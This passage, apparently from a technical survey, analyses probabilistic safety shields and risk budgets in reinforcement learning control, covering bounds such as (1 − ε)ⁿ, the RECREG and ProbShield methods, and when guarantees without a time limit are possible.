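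Suppose the pole tips past its limit at step 90. The shield last approved an action at step 83, and the backup has acted ever since. Steps 83 to 90 are the kind of recovery the shield simulated before approving the action, but this one failed under the real disturbances. The failure is therefore attributed to the approval at step 83. No failure can happen before the first approval, because until then the backup keeps the cart in the invariant set.

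The bound follows in three steps:

1. Divide the run into stretches. Each stretch begins with an approved action and ends just before the next approval.
2. After the first action of a stretch, only the backup acts. The system can become unsafe in that stretch only if the recovery fails, which has a probability of at most ε whatever happened earlier.
3. The system therefore gets through the first stretch safely with a probability of at least 1 − ε, through the first two with at least (1 − ε)², and through all n with at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

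So **P(the whole run is safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nε**. The last expression subtracts the sum of the n risks from 1. The two bounds are almost equal when nε is small.

Here n is the largest number of approvals the run can contain, which is at most the number of steps. Refusals add nothing to the total risk, because the last approval already covered the recovery. Once the backup has brought the system into the invariant set, the system can stay there indefinitely without adding to the total.

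The multiplication only requires the limit ε to hold from whatever state the earlier steps have led to, so the stretches need not be independent. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for a controller without a backup. If the probability of leaving the safe set in one step is at most ε from every safe state, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. The exponent there is the total number of steps, whereas with a shield it is only the number of approvals.

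Wind can violate the requirement if a gust is already blowing when the shield runs its test but the simulations sample new wind conditions. The real risk may then be well above ε, so the model's state has to include the current wind.

The starting state can also add risk. Goodall and Belardinelli argue from the last approved action too, but they allow the backup a risk of failure from the starting state as high as the limit for the whole run. Their printed theorem does not add this risk to the risk from approvals. Suppose the limit is 10% over 100 steps, with 0.1% allowed per approval. If the backup acts first and fails immediately in 9% of runs, and the learned policy then gets 99 approvals that each carry a 0.1% risk of immediate failure, the total risk is about 17.6%. A designer should add the starting risk separately, which at most doubles the total. The starting risk is zero for a run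 that starts in the invariant set.

Refusing an action adds no risk only because each simulated recovery has to end in the invariant set. Many probabilistic shields instead look a fixed number of steps ahead and allow an action if some continuation is likely to stay safe for that long. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a system with such a shield may still reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds, and earlier approvals don't cover what happens after that.

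### What is left after 200 approvals

The table gives the smallest probability of a safe run that the bound guarantees, still assuming that the test makes no mistakes:

| Risk per approval (ε) | Approvals (n) | Guaranteed by (1 − ε)ⁿ | Guaranteed by 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 36% | Nothing |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.004% | Nothing |
| 0.01 | 200 | 13% | Nothing |
| 0.001 | 200 | 82% | 80% |
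| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | Nothing |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 99% | 99% |

With ε = 0.05, the setting used for the 59 simulations, the guarantee drops below 50% after 14 approvals. As a rule of thumb, it falls to about 37% after 1/ε approvals.

Mestres and colleagues also solve their formula for the per-step risk. The total risk over H steps stays below r if each step's risk is at most 1 − (1 − r)^(1/H), which is very close to r/H when r is small. A total risk of 1% over 200 steps therefore requires ε of about 0.00005. If δ has the same value, the sampling test needs about 198,000 simulations before every action. That would take more than 20 minutes per decision at the speed Bastani and colleagues measured on the cart-pole.

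The bound on total risk depends on the number of decisions, not on how long the run lasts. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, and keeping the bound for that hour to 1% would need about 54 million simulations per decision. Deciding more often lets a shield brake later, as with the car approaching an obstacle, but it also weakens this bound for a run of the same duration.

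Checking several steps at once reduces n. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of safely finishing an option, which is a behaviour lasting several steps. If every option lasted 20 steps, a 200-step run would need only ten approvals, and a 5% risk for each would still guarantee about a 60% chance of a safe run. However, keeping the risk below 5% is harder for a long option than for a single action. The method also learns its estimate from experience, so errors in the estimate could invalidate the bound. In simulated navigation tasks, it made training considerably safer than step-by-step checks did, with similar task performance.

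### Adding the test's own mistakes

A real test can also approve an action whose risk is above ε, with probability up to δ. This can happen at every test, so the confidence error grows with the number of tests, not just the number of approvals. Over T tests, the probability of at least one such mistake is at most Tδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 tests.

Adding nε and Tδ is needlessly pessimistic because it treats every mistaken approval as a certain failure. Approving an action with a 6% risk is a mistake when ε is 5%, but recovery still succeeds 94% of the time.

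A sharper count looks at the only combination that does harm, an approval followed by a failed recovery. For an action with true risk p, this has a probability of

p(1 − p)ᴷ.

An action is most likely to pass the test and then fail when its risk is p = 1/(K + 1), because riskier actions pass less often and safer ones fail less often. With K = 59, that risk is 1.7%. Such an action passes 37% of the time, so the probability that it passes and then fails is about 0.62%. This limit applies at every test, whatever the learned policy proposes, and it already accounts for both the test's error in passing a risky action and the chance that the action then fails.

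Over 200 tests, these probabilities still add up to about 1.24, which is above 1 and so gives no guarantee. Multiplying the chances of avoiding failure on each test gives (1 − 0.0062)²⁰⁰, or about 29%. This is far better than 0.004% and no longer assumes a perfect test, but it is still too low for running a dangerous machine.

By the sharper count, about 7,400 simulations per decision are enough to keep the total risk below 1% over 200 steps, compared with 198,000 before. The larger number gives high confidence that no approved action has a risk above 0.00005, which a designer who only wants the run to be safe does not need. Even 7,400 simulations would take the cart-pole's shield about 50 seconds per decision without parallel computing.

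### A weak bound and a dangerous machine

Very different systems can have the same per-step risk, so a guarantee of 0.004% per step does not mean that the cart will probably drop its pole during a run.

At one extreme, suppose every approved action has a 5% chance of tipping the pole over at the next step. The pole then stays up through 200 approved actions with a probability of exactly 0.95²⁰⁰, so improving the formula requires further assumptions.

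At the other extreme, suppose a car drives along an icy road at a speed from which an emergency stop would fail 5% of the time. Every approval carries the full 5% risk, but the car never has to attempt a stop if the road stays clear and the learned policy drives well. Each new approval replaces the emergency stop that the previous one would have relied on, so the car can drive all day without an accident.

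The per-step risk ε is an upper limit. Failure becomes likely only when the risk also has a lower limit. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a system that has at least a 30% chance of failing at every step, whatever action the controller takes. That system has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten steps.

Experiments can help tell these cases apart. The 100 safe runs per task that Bastani and colleagues reported are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3% per run. If a run contained 200 approvals, that rate would mean an average risk of about 0.015% per approval, less than 1/300 of the permitted 5%.

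Still, a robot that fails in 3% of its runs would have about 30 accidents in a thousand runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% per run takes 299 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers come from the same formula as K, with a whole run in place of a simulated recovery. The length of a run does not weaken the result, because each run counts as one success or failure.

But the result applies only to the learned policy, task and disturbances in the test. If engineers retrain the policy, they have to start counting again. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is so low because it holds for every learned policy, including one that proposes the riskiest action the shield allows.

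### Why a limit on each action is not a limit on the total

A shield that judges each action separately ignores the risk already taken during the run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem also affects shields that use exact probabilities. One common type blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. In the paper's example, the risk limit for the whole run is 10%. The shield allows a somewhat risky action in each of the first two states, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. The second risky action is acceptable only after a safer first action, and a shield that uses only the current state cannot take the first action into account.

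Remembering the past does not solve the problem completely. Suppose the probability of failure must not exceed 50%, and the system is equally likely to enter either of two states. Each state has one harmless action and one that always causes failure. A policy that would take the fatal action in only one of the states fails half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that would take it in both always fails. The shield observes only the state that the run has reached, so it cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other one. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without interfering with at least one policy that already meets it.

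The same growth appears when the limit is on a cost, such as the battery power a crop-spraying drone uses. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for high reward and another for low cost, and choose between their actions at every step. The method allows an action if the cost so far, plus the expected cost of taking the action and then following the low-cost policy, is within the budget κ. If neither action qualifies, the method takes the one with the lower expected cost.

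They prove that, from step t of a run of T steps, the expected remaining cost is at most

max(lowest achievable cost, remaining budget) + (T − t)ε.

In this formula, ε is the largest possible difference in lowest achievable cost between the states that one action can lead to, not a probability. With a budget of 10, a run of 100 steps and ε = 0.5, the bound is 60 at the start, provided the budget is achievable.

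To see where the extra cost comes from, suppose the budget is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest achievable cost is 8 or to one where it is 12. The average is 10, so the method allows the action. After the lucky outcome, it may use the remaining 2 units to gain more reward, bringing the total to 10. After the unlucky outcome, the total is at least 12. The expected cost is then at least 11, although every decision respected the budget. If the next state is always certain, ε is zero and the excess disappears.

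In the experiments, the better of two versions stayed within its cost limits on average in 34 of 38 tasks, while the best earlier method did so in 19. The theorem assumes perfect cost estimates, which the experiments did not have, so these results are better evidence about the method than the bound is.

The total error over a run can grow more slowly than the number of steps. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) analyses errors in learned estimates of future reward. If the one-step errors average zero and are only weakly related, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If they all have the same sign, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. For one-step errors of size 0.1 over 100 steps, the total is about 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Failure probabilities cannot cancel in this way, because a safe step does not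 undo an earlier crash.

### Errors that count once

Some errors do not grow with the run at all:

| Source of error | When it counts | Largest contribution to the risk of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances during an approved action and its recovery | At every approval | nε |
| Chance in a test that draws new samples | At every test | Tδ |
| True model outside the range the designer assumed | Once | The probability of this, for any length of run |
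| Mistake in the proof that a set is invariant | Once | The probability of this, for any length of run |

Bastani and colleagues extend their method to a machine whose motion is partly unknown. The designer chooses a range that contains the unknown part with probability at least 1 − ε′, and proves that the backup's invariant set remains invariant across that range. This lowers the probability of a safe run by ε′ only once, however long the run is.

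The same distinction matters for the version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method that estimates its model from data. After enough observations of every action in every state, the whole model is accurate enough with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the shield keeps this model and calculates each risk from it exactly, later checks add no further statistical error. If it estimates each risk by sampling paths from the model, each check again adds a failure probability of up to δ.

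Their theorem does not separate the two cases and adds an error of 2δ for every step of the run. With δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, the total is 0.4. Counting the model's error only once gives 0.001 for exact calculation and 0.201 for sampling. In an endless run with constant δ, the theorem's sum is infinite, so it provides no guarantee, although the upper limit for exact calculation would still be 0.001.

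The model error that the designer tolerates affects every check. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract a margin for this error from the permitted risk, so the shield refuses more actions. The chance that the error is larger than assumed counts only once over the run.

An error that counts once can still do more damage than one that counts at every step. Suppose a hundred robots use the same proof, and the proof has a 1% chance of being wrong. There is a 99% chance that the proof holds for all of them and a 1% chance that it holds for none. The designer should therefore not expect one faulty robot among the hundred, and running more robots does not average the risk out.

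### Do these shields suit long runs?

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that shields with statistical guarantees are unsuitable for long or infinite runs, because their statistical error accumulates at each state.

Bastani and colleagues' theorem for infinitely long runs applies only if the shield reduces ε and δ at every step, fast enough that their sums stay finite. Bastani and colleagues expect practical shields to keep both constant.

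Žikelić and colleagues are therefore right about the shield that people would actually run, including the one in the 2021 experiments. That shield's guarantee approaches zero as the number of approvals grows. In its comparison with verification in advance, the 2021 paper describes its method as safe over an unbounded run, but the running times it reports are for a fixed number of simulations per decision, which does not provide that safety.

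The objection doesn't hold for every shield of this kind. The theorem with shrinking ε is a counterexample for infinite runs, although its tests become ever more demanding. For finite runs, how long is too long depends on ε. A thousand approvals with a risk of 0.00001 each still guarantee a 99% probability of staying safe, while twenty with a risk of 0.05 each guarantee only 36%. The objection also concerns what anyone can prove, not how often the machines fail, so it is compatible with the hundred safe runs per task.

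Žikelić and colleagues propose replacing the repeated tests with a certificate, a single function that bounds the probability of failure over the entire run. A program proves the certificate valid before the run, so no sampling error builds up. However, the proof applies to only one policy, so engineers need a new proof after retraining.

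## Dividing a fixed risk over many steps

Because the bound from the last section adds up the risks of all approved actions, a designer can choose a total risk ε for the whole run, such as 5%, and give each step t a share εₜ of it. This total is called the risk budget. The shield approves an action at step t only if the action's estimated risk is at most εₜ. If the shares add up to no more than ε, the approved actions together carry a risk of at most ε. There are several ways to divide this budget among the steps.

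### Equal shares and shrinking shares

If the designer knows the length T of the run, each step can get an equal share of the risk, ε/T. A total risk of 5% over 200 steps allows 0.025% per step. The confidence error δ must also be divided among the steps, because the sampling test can make a mistake at each one. If δ is also 5% and is divided equally, the formula for K gives about 33,000 simulations before each approval. On the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues needed about 6.6 milliseconds per simulation, so each decision would take more than three and a half minutes. After step 200, the allowed risk is used up and the backup has to take over.

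An endless run has no T to divide by, so the shares have to shrink. Bastani and colleagues use

**εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)**, with t counted from 0,

and the same series for δ. The shares add up to exactly ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. This series spends its budget early. The first step gets 61% of the total and the first ten steps get 94%, while all the steps after the hundredth share 0.6%. Compared with equal shares over 200 steps, the series is more generous for the first eleven steps and stricter from then on.

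### Why the series protects an endless run

Suppose that the model is exact and the run starts in the backup's invariant set. The proof uses the earlier argument that traces every failure to the last approval before it:

1. The system can become unsafe only if, at some step t, the shield approves an action and the recovery from that action then fails.
2. If the action's risk is above εₜ, the approval is a mistake, which has a probability of at most δₜ. If the action's risk is at most εₜ, the recovery fails with a probability of at most εₜ.
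3. Adding these limits over all steps gives at most δ + ε, however long the run lasts.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the system therefore stays safe forever with a probability of at least 90%.

The appendix by Bastani and colleagues uses a different argument, and one step of it is wrong. They compare the real shield with an ideal one that knows every risk exactly, and argue that the two behave identically for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requires limits on both wrong approvals and wrong rejections by the sampling test, but their lemma limits only wrong approvals. Suppose the learned policy's first action has a risk of 1%. The share of the risk allotted to step 0 is about 3%, so the ideal shield approves the action. The real shield runs 114 simulations and rejects the action if any fails, which happens with a probability of 68%. The two shields therefore differ at the first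 step in 68% of runs, whereas the argument allows them to differ in at most 5%.

A wrong refusal does little harm because it only starts the backup early. Like any refusal, it adds no risk beyond what is already counted in the budget. The three steps above don't depend on refusals being correct, so the limit of δ + ε still holds.

Bastani and colleagues state their theorem in a slightly stronger form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the test's random numbers, the chance of an accident is at most ε. Their proof doesn't quite establish this. The wind affects which states the shield has to test, so the same random numbers can lead to a mistaken approval in some winds but not in others. The combined limit avoids this problem. It is also more useful for most purposes, since an accident does the same damage whether bad luck in the test or in the weather caused it.

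### What the series costs

As the shares shrink, the test needs more simulations. The table uses ε = δ = 0.05 and the speed measured on the cart-pole. Its last column gives the probability that the shield approves an action whose true risk is one in 100,000.

| Step | Share of the risk budget (εₜ) | Simulations before an approval | Time for the decision | Chance of approval at a true risk of 0.00001 |
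|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 114 | 0.75 seconds | 99.9% |
| 9 | 0.0003 | About 27,000 | 3 minutes | 77% |
| 20 | 0.00007 | About 139,000 | 15 minutes | 25% |
| 99 | 0.000003 | About 4.2 million | More than 7 hours | Practically zero |
| 999 | 0.00000003 | About 570 million | 6 weeks | Practically zero |

The number of simulations grows slightly faster than the square of the number of steps. If every action passed, the first hundred decisions would take about ten days.

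The shield can safely refuse any action whose test runs out of time, but with one second per decision it could approve only the first action. The test at the second step already needs 640 simulations, which take about four seconds.

The designer can choose a series that shrinks more slowly, but if the shares never increase, the nth share can be at most ε/n, because the first n shares are all at least as large as the nth and together can't exceed ε. The same limit applies to δ, so at the thousandth step any such series needs at least as many simulations as equal shares over 1,000 steps would, or about 198,000 simulations.

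The tighter count from the last section, which includes only approvals followed by a failed recovery, also reduces the number of simulations needed. Dividing a total failure probability of 10% according to the same series then requires about 60,000 simulations at step 99 instead of 4.2 million. Running them still takes almost seven minutes for one decision, and the number required keeps growing with the square of the step number.

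### How the backup ends up in control for good

Faster or parallel computers can reduce computing time, but not the larger problem, which is shown in the last column of the table.

Even a very safe policy, whose actions each carry a risk of 0.00001, will almost always be refused at later steps, because a single failed simulation is enough for a refusal and at least one among millions is almost certain to fail. The chance of approval drops below one half at step 15 and is below one in 10¹⁷ by step 99. If every action the policy proposes has this risk, the policy acts about 16 times on average in an endless run, nearly always within the first 40 steps, and the backup has control from then on.

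From step 55 on, each step's share of the budget is smaller than the action's risk of 0.00001, so the shield would have to refuse the action even if it could measure that risk exactly. The total budget of 5% would cover 5,000 such actions, but the series assigns most of it to the first few steps, when the policy doesn't need it.

The theorem is therefore true, but after a few dozen steps the system it describes usually runs only the backup controller. The exception is an action with no risk, which passes any number of simulations. Such actions can exist when the disturbances are bounded, as the theorem assumes.

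A designer can waste less of the budget by moving to the next share of ε only after an approval. This is valid because refusals add no risk of a failed recovery. The share of ε then stays the same while the shield refuses a policy, but the shares of δ still have to shrink at every test. Holding ε's share fixed during refusals postpones the final handover but doesn't prevent it, because every approval still makes the next share smaller.

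### A threshold for each action

If a system has a manageable number of states and the designer knows the probabilities of moving between them, a program can calculate each risk exactly. Using a tiny threshold then takes no more computing time than using a large one. The designer still has to choose the threshold.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. For each action, a program computes the lowest accident probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most m times that of the safest action, where the designer chooses m. With m = 1, only the safest actions pass. Even where every action is dangerous, the shield allows at least one, because the safest action always passes.

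The rule sets no risk budget for the whole run, and the total risk can exceed m times the minimum. Suppose the safest action has a 0.1% chance of an immediate crash at every step, and the program looks ten steps ahead. Ten safest actions in a row carry a risk of about 1%, so with m = 2 the shield allows an action if the ten-step risk is at most 2%. The calculation optimistically assumes that the agent will choose the safest action in the next nine steps. Those steps carry a risk of about 0.9%, so the first action can carry about 1.1%. The shield repeats this calculation at each step, so the agent can take a 1.1% risk every time. Over 100 steps, it crashes with a probability of 67%, compared with 9.5% for an agent that always takes the safest action.

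Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may cause a violation with high probability. They describe a stricter version that calculates the risk of each action assuming the worst possible later choices, then compares that risk with a fixed limit. Its guarantee holds whatever the agent does later, but there may be states where no action passes, and the agent may be too restricted to do its task.

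Their experiments show the benefits and limits of looking only a short way ahead. In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, they used a shield with a ten-step horizon to help the player avoid the ghosts. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². During 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of the time with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts, it won 40% with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, four ghosts could surround the player more than ten steps before catching it, and the agent never won, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340.

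### Charging only for the risk already taken

In their paper on RECREG, the method that trains its own backup, Goodall and Belardinelli discuss a less wasteful way to use a risk budget. They consider equal shares typically too cautious, and they also reject the obvious alternative of subtracting the full risk of each approved action from the remaining budget.

Suppose the risk budget is 5% and each action carries a total risk of 1%. Only 0.01 percentage points of that is the risk of an accident at the next step, and the rest is the risk that the backup would fail later. If the learned policy gets control back at the next step, most of the backup's recovery never takes place, but subtracting the full 1% each time would still exhaust the budget after five actions.

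They therefore keep a running balance that subtracts only the immediate risk and takes into account that the system has survived the step. If the balance is b and the immediate risk is r, the new balance is

(b − r) / (1 − r).

The formula follows from setting b equal to the chance of failing now, r, plus (1 − r) times the chance of failing later. In the example, the policy could act about 410 times before the balance fell below the 1% required for each action.

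This rule doesn't enforce the budget. Suppose that each action has a 4% chance of taking the system into a state where a crash two steps later is unavoidable, and otherwise leaves it safe. The immediate risk is zero, so the balance stays at 5% and the shield approves every action. After 20 actions, the probability that the system has entered such a state is 56%.

RECREG's safety theorem requires the thresholds of all steps to add up to no more than ε. It doesn't cover the running balance, which lets each action use the whole remaining balance as its threshold. In the example, the thresholds add up to 100% after 20 steps.

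### Splitting the budget among the possible next states

The balance in that example should depend on what happens after the action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does this, which Goodall and Belardinelli later call ProbShield. It attaches a number to every state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of an accident that the agent may still cause from there. At the start, the level is the limit for the whole run. Along with each action, the agent names a level for every state that the action might lead to. The shield imposes two conditions:

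- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No state gets a level below the lowest risk that anyone could achieve from it.

In the example, the lowest achievable risk from the doomed state is 100%, so its level must be 1. That uses 4 of the 5 percentage points. The agent can then give the safe state a level of at most 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. From the safe state, a second action with a 4% risk violates the conditions, so the shield blocks it.

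The guarantee for the whole run follows from the same two conditions: an unsafe state must have level 1, and the average level never rises from one step to the next. If the run starts at a level of 5%, the probability that it ever reaches level 1 is at most 5%. This holds even for an endless run, without shrinking thresholds, so the agent can save its risk budget until it needs it.

Setting the levels in advance also resolves the earlier case in which chance leads to one of two states and each state has one fatal action. With a limit of 50%, the agent must now assign a level to each state before it reaches either one, for example 1 to the first and 0 to the second. It can then take the fatal action only in the first state.

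Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the lowest achievable risk of every state is known exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the risk limit. In practice the program approximates these risks, and it must not underestimate them. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches them from below, so stopping it early would make the agent's situation look safer than it is. The researchers therefore used a variant that also computes upper bounds.

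They tested the shield on six small tasks, including a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agent stayed within them throughout training. Two standard methods that learn to stay within a limit instead of enforcing it also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a good policy for every task. On the task with a lake of lava, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one because the direct route was too risky and it had to find the bridge or a way around.

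The method requires the true probabilities of everything that matters for safety. It also complicates each decision, since the agent has to choose a level for every possible next state as well as an action.

### What RECREG guarantees

In RECREG, the shield allows an action at step t if the probability of an accident, with the backup in control from the next step on, is below εₜ, that step's share of the total risk. Otherwise the backup acts. RECREG suggests equal shares for runs of known length, and the same series that Bastani and colleagues used for endless runs.

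Their safety theorem bounds the risk of the whole run by ε if the shares add up to at most ε and the backup's own risk from every starting state is below ε. The printed proof leaves the backup's starting risk out of the sum, as the last section showed. A designer who wants to limit the total risk to 5% could reserve 1% for the starting risk and divide the other 4% among the approvals. The theorem holds for any learned policy and doesn't require the best possible backup.

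The method's three modes differ in speed. The exact mode, which uses the true probabilities, only looks up risks calculated in advance, so it made 2,000 to 2,600 decisions a second in the experiments. Tiny thresholds therefore don't slow it down, but with the shrinking series it would still reject an action with a risk of 0.00001 from step 55 on. The model-based mode, which estimates the probabilities, made 27 to 90 decisions a second with 10,000 simulations per check. The model-free mode, which learns the risks directly, is as fast as the exact one.

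The two learning modes look only a fixed number of steps ahead. For their guarantee to hold, if an action's total risk reaches εₜ, its risk within those steps must also reach εₜ. This condition can easily fail. In one test task, the agent manages a buffer of data packets that must not become empty during 40 steps. At each step, a packet leaves with a probability of 70%, and a new one arrives with a probability of 90% if the agent chooses "fast" or 10% if it chooses "slow". With a limit of 4% for the episode, the equal share is 0.1% per step. Choosing "slow" with five packets left, and "fast" from then on, carries a risk of about 0.3% over the episode, but the chance that the buffer empties within five steps is about 0.0015%. Goodall and Belardinelli list a lookahead of five steps for this task, so with equal shares the shield would approve an action with about three times the permitted risk.

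### RECREG against ProbShield

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield on four tasks, giving both methods the true probabilities. In the buffer task, the agent loses one point each time it chooses "fast".

| Task | Required share of safe episodes | Safe episodes, RECREG | Safe episodes, ProbShield | Reward, RECREG | Reward, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
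| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Small *Pac-Man* | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on all four, even though ProbShield can in theory reach the best reward that the limit allows. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. The explanation is plausible, and both also worked on ProbShield, so they had no obvious reason to treat it unfairly.

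The buffer task is not a fair comparison, though, because the paper's settings give ProbShield a limit of 1% and RECREG a limit of 4%. An agent that may fail less often has to choose "fast" more often, so at least part of ProbShield's lower reward comes from the stricter limit. In the last two tasks, where both methods had the same limit, RECREG's reward was 38% higher on the grid and 3% higher in *Pac-Man*.

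RECREG's result of 0.951 on the buffer is below the required 0.96. The standard error is 0.009, so the true value could well be 0.96 or higher, and Goodall and Belardinelli count the requirement as met within experimental error. But equal shares would probably have left a wide margin, because the test counts the risk of a whole recovery against each approval, and most of those recoveries never happen. A result this close to the limit suggests that the experiment used the running balance. If so, the theorem does not apply, and the true failure rate could also be above 4%.

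The learning modes had more trouble with large models. In the small *Pac-Man*, which has 8,124 states, the model-free mode was safe in only 89.4% of episodes, below the 99% target. The model-based mode reached 98.4%, but it avoided the ghost mostly by giving up on the food, so it earned a reward of just 0.063, compared with 0.995 for the exact mode.

Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a neural network that predicts what happens next from images. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, they required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rate was 86% lower than with the same learning system without a shield, and the average score was slightly higher. For these experiments, they fixed the threshold at 1% per step. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to 270, even though the risk of a violation during a run can't exceed 1.

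## When a guarantee without a time limit is possible

A shrinking risk budget protects an endless run mainly by leaving the backup controller in charge permanently. That helps only if the backup can keep the system safe forever, and for some systems no controller can do this.

### Why some systems always fail in the end

Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the controller does, the system has a probability of at least q of leaving the safe set within the next m steps. Divide the run into blocks of m steps. The system survives each block with a probability of at most 1 − q, so

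**P(safe for n blocks) ≤ (1 − q)ⁿ**,

which tends to zero as n grows. With q = 0.001 and m = 100, the system survives 100,000 steps with a probability of at most 37%, and a million steps with at most 0.005%. The formula resembles the earlier bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, but that one limits what a designer can prove, whereas this one limits how safe the machine can be.

Unbounded noise usually creates such a q. In the example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, the next state is the action plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the state has to stay between −1 and 1. The best action is always 0, and even then the noise takes the state outside that range in about 32% of steps. A stronger motor wouldn't help, because the noise is added after the controller has chosen its action.

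The same thing happens in larger systems if the safe set is bounded, the actions are limited and the noise reaches every state variable. From any state, a large enough gust pushes the system out of the safe set, and such a gust always has a positive probability. This probability is lower in the middle of the safe set than at the edge, but its minimum, q, is above zero. The argument uses blocks because the noise sometimes needs several steps to take effect. For example, a gust may first change how fast a pole is turning and only later its angle.

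A shield only chooses among the available actions, so it can't guarantee safety forever in such a system either. Papers that assume normal noise therefore tend to guarantee safety only for a limited time. Examples include *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025).

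Even when failure is certain eventually, it may take a very long time. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2, a controller making ten decisions a second would fail about once every two days. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would fail on average after about 200 trillion years. The second figure is not a realistic estimate, because no real noise is known to follow the normal distribution that far out, but it shows that the impossibility of a guarantee without a time limit can be irrelevant in practice.

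Designers often assume that noise never exceeds some limit, then prove that the system stays safe forever under that assumption. The remaining risk is that the noise does exceed the limit. If the true noise is normally distributed and the limit is five standard deviations, the probability of exceeding it is about 0.00006% at each step. Over a million steps, the probability that this happens at least once is 44%.

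The impossibility has exceptions. Noise proportional to the distance from rest disappears at rest, so a system exactly at rest stays there. An unbounded safe set can also help. Suppose a ship starts 3 kilometres from the shore and moves away by an average of 1 kilometre an hour, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 kilometre each hour. The danger shrinks as the ship gets farther out, and the probability that it is ever ashore at an hourly check is at most 0.25%.

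In continuous time, a controller can respond at every instant. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) confirms that one type of barrier function then gives safety with probability one despite normally distributed noise. The paper also discusses how this guarantee depends on controls that can grow without limit, which real actuators can't produce, and shows that a 2021 theorem promising the same guarantee for another type of barrier function is false.

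### Either some state is perfectly safe or every state fails

Bounded disturbances make endless safety possible but don't ensure it. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. The result assumes that the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance, and that the safe set is closed and bounded. It also assumes that the disturbances are drawn independently from a known, closed and bounded set in which every neighbourhood has a positive probability.

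One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. The other direction takes three steps:

1. Give every state a score, the probability that the system stays safe forever from there. On a closed and bounded safe set, some state has the highest score. Call the states that share it the best states.
2. A safe state's score is the average score of its possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. From a best state, this average equals the highest score, and no next state can exceed it. The next state is therefore also a best state, with probability one.
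3. Suppose some disturbance could still take the system from a best state to a worse one. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same, and together they have a positive probability. This contradicts step 2, so the best states form a robust invariant set.

The highest score is therefore either 1, meaning some state is safe with certainty, or 0, meaning the system eventually fails from every state.

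For example, suppose each step halves the state and adds a disturbance, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. If disturbances are at most 0.5 in size, the state never leaves this range. If they can reach 0.51, a long enough series in the same direction pushes the state past 1 from anywhere in the range, so there is no robust invariant set and the system is certain to fail eventually. Starting from 0, this takes at least six near-maximum disturbances in a row, so the system may run for a very long time before it fails. Still, a 2% error in the assumed limit is enough to turn certain safety into certain eventual failure.

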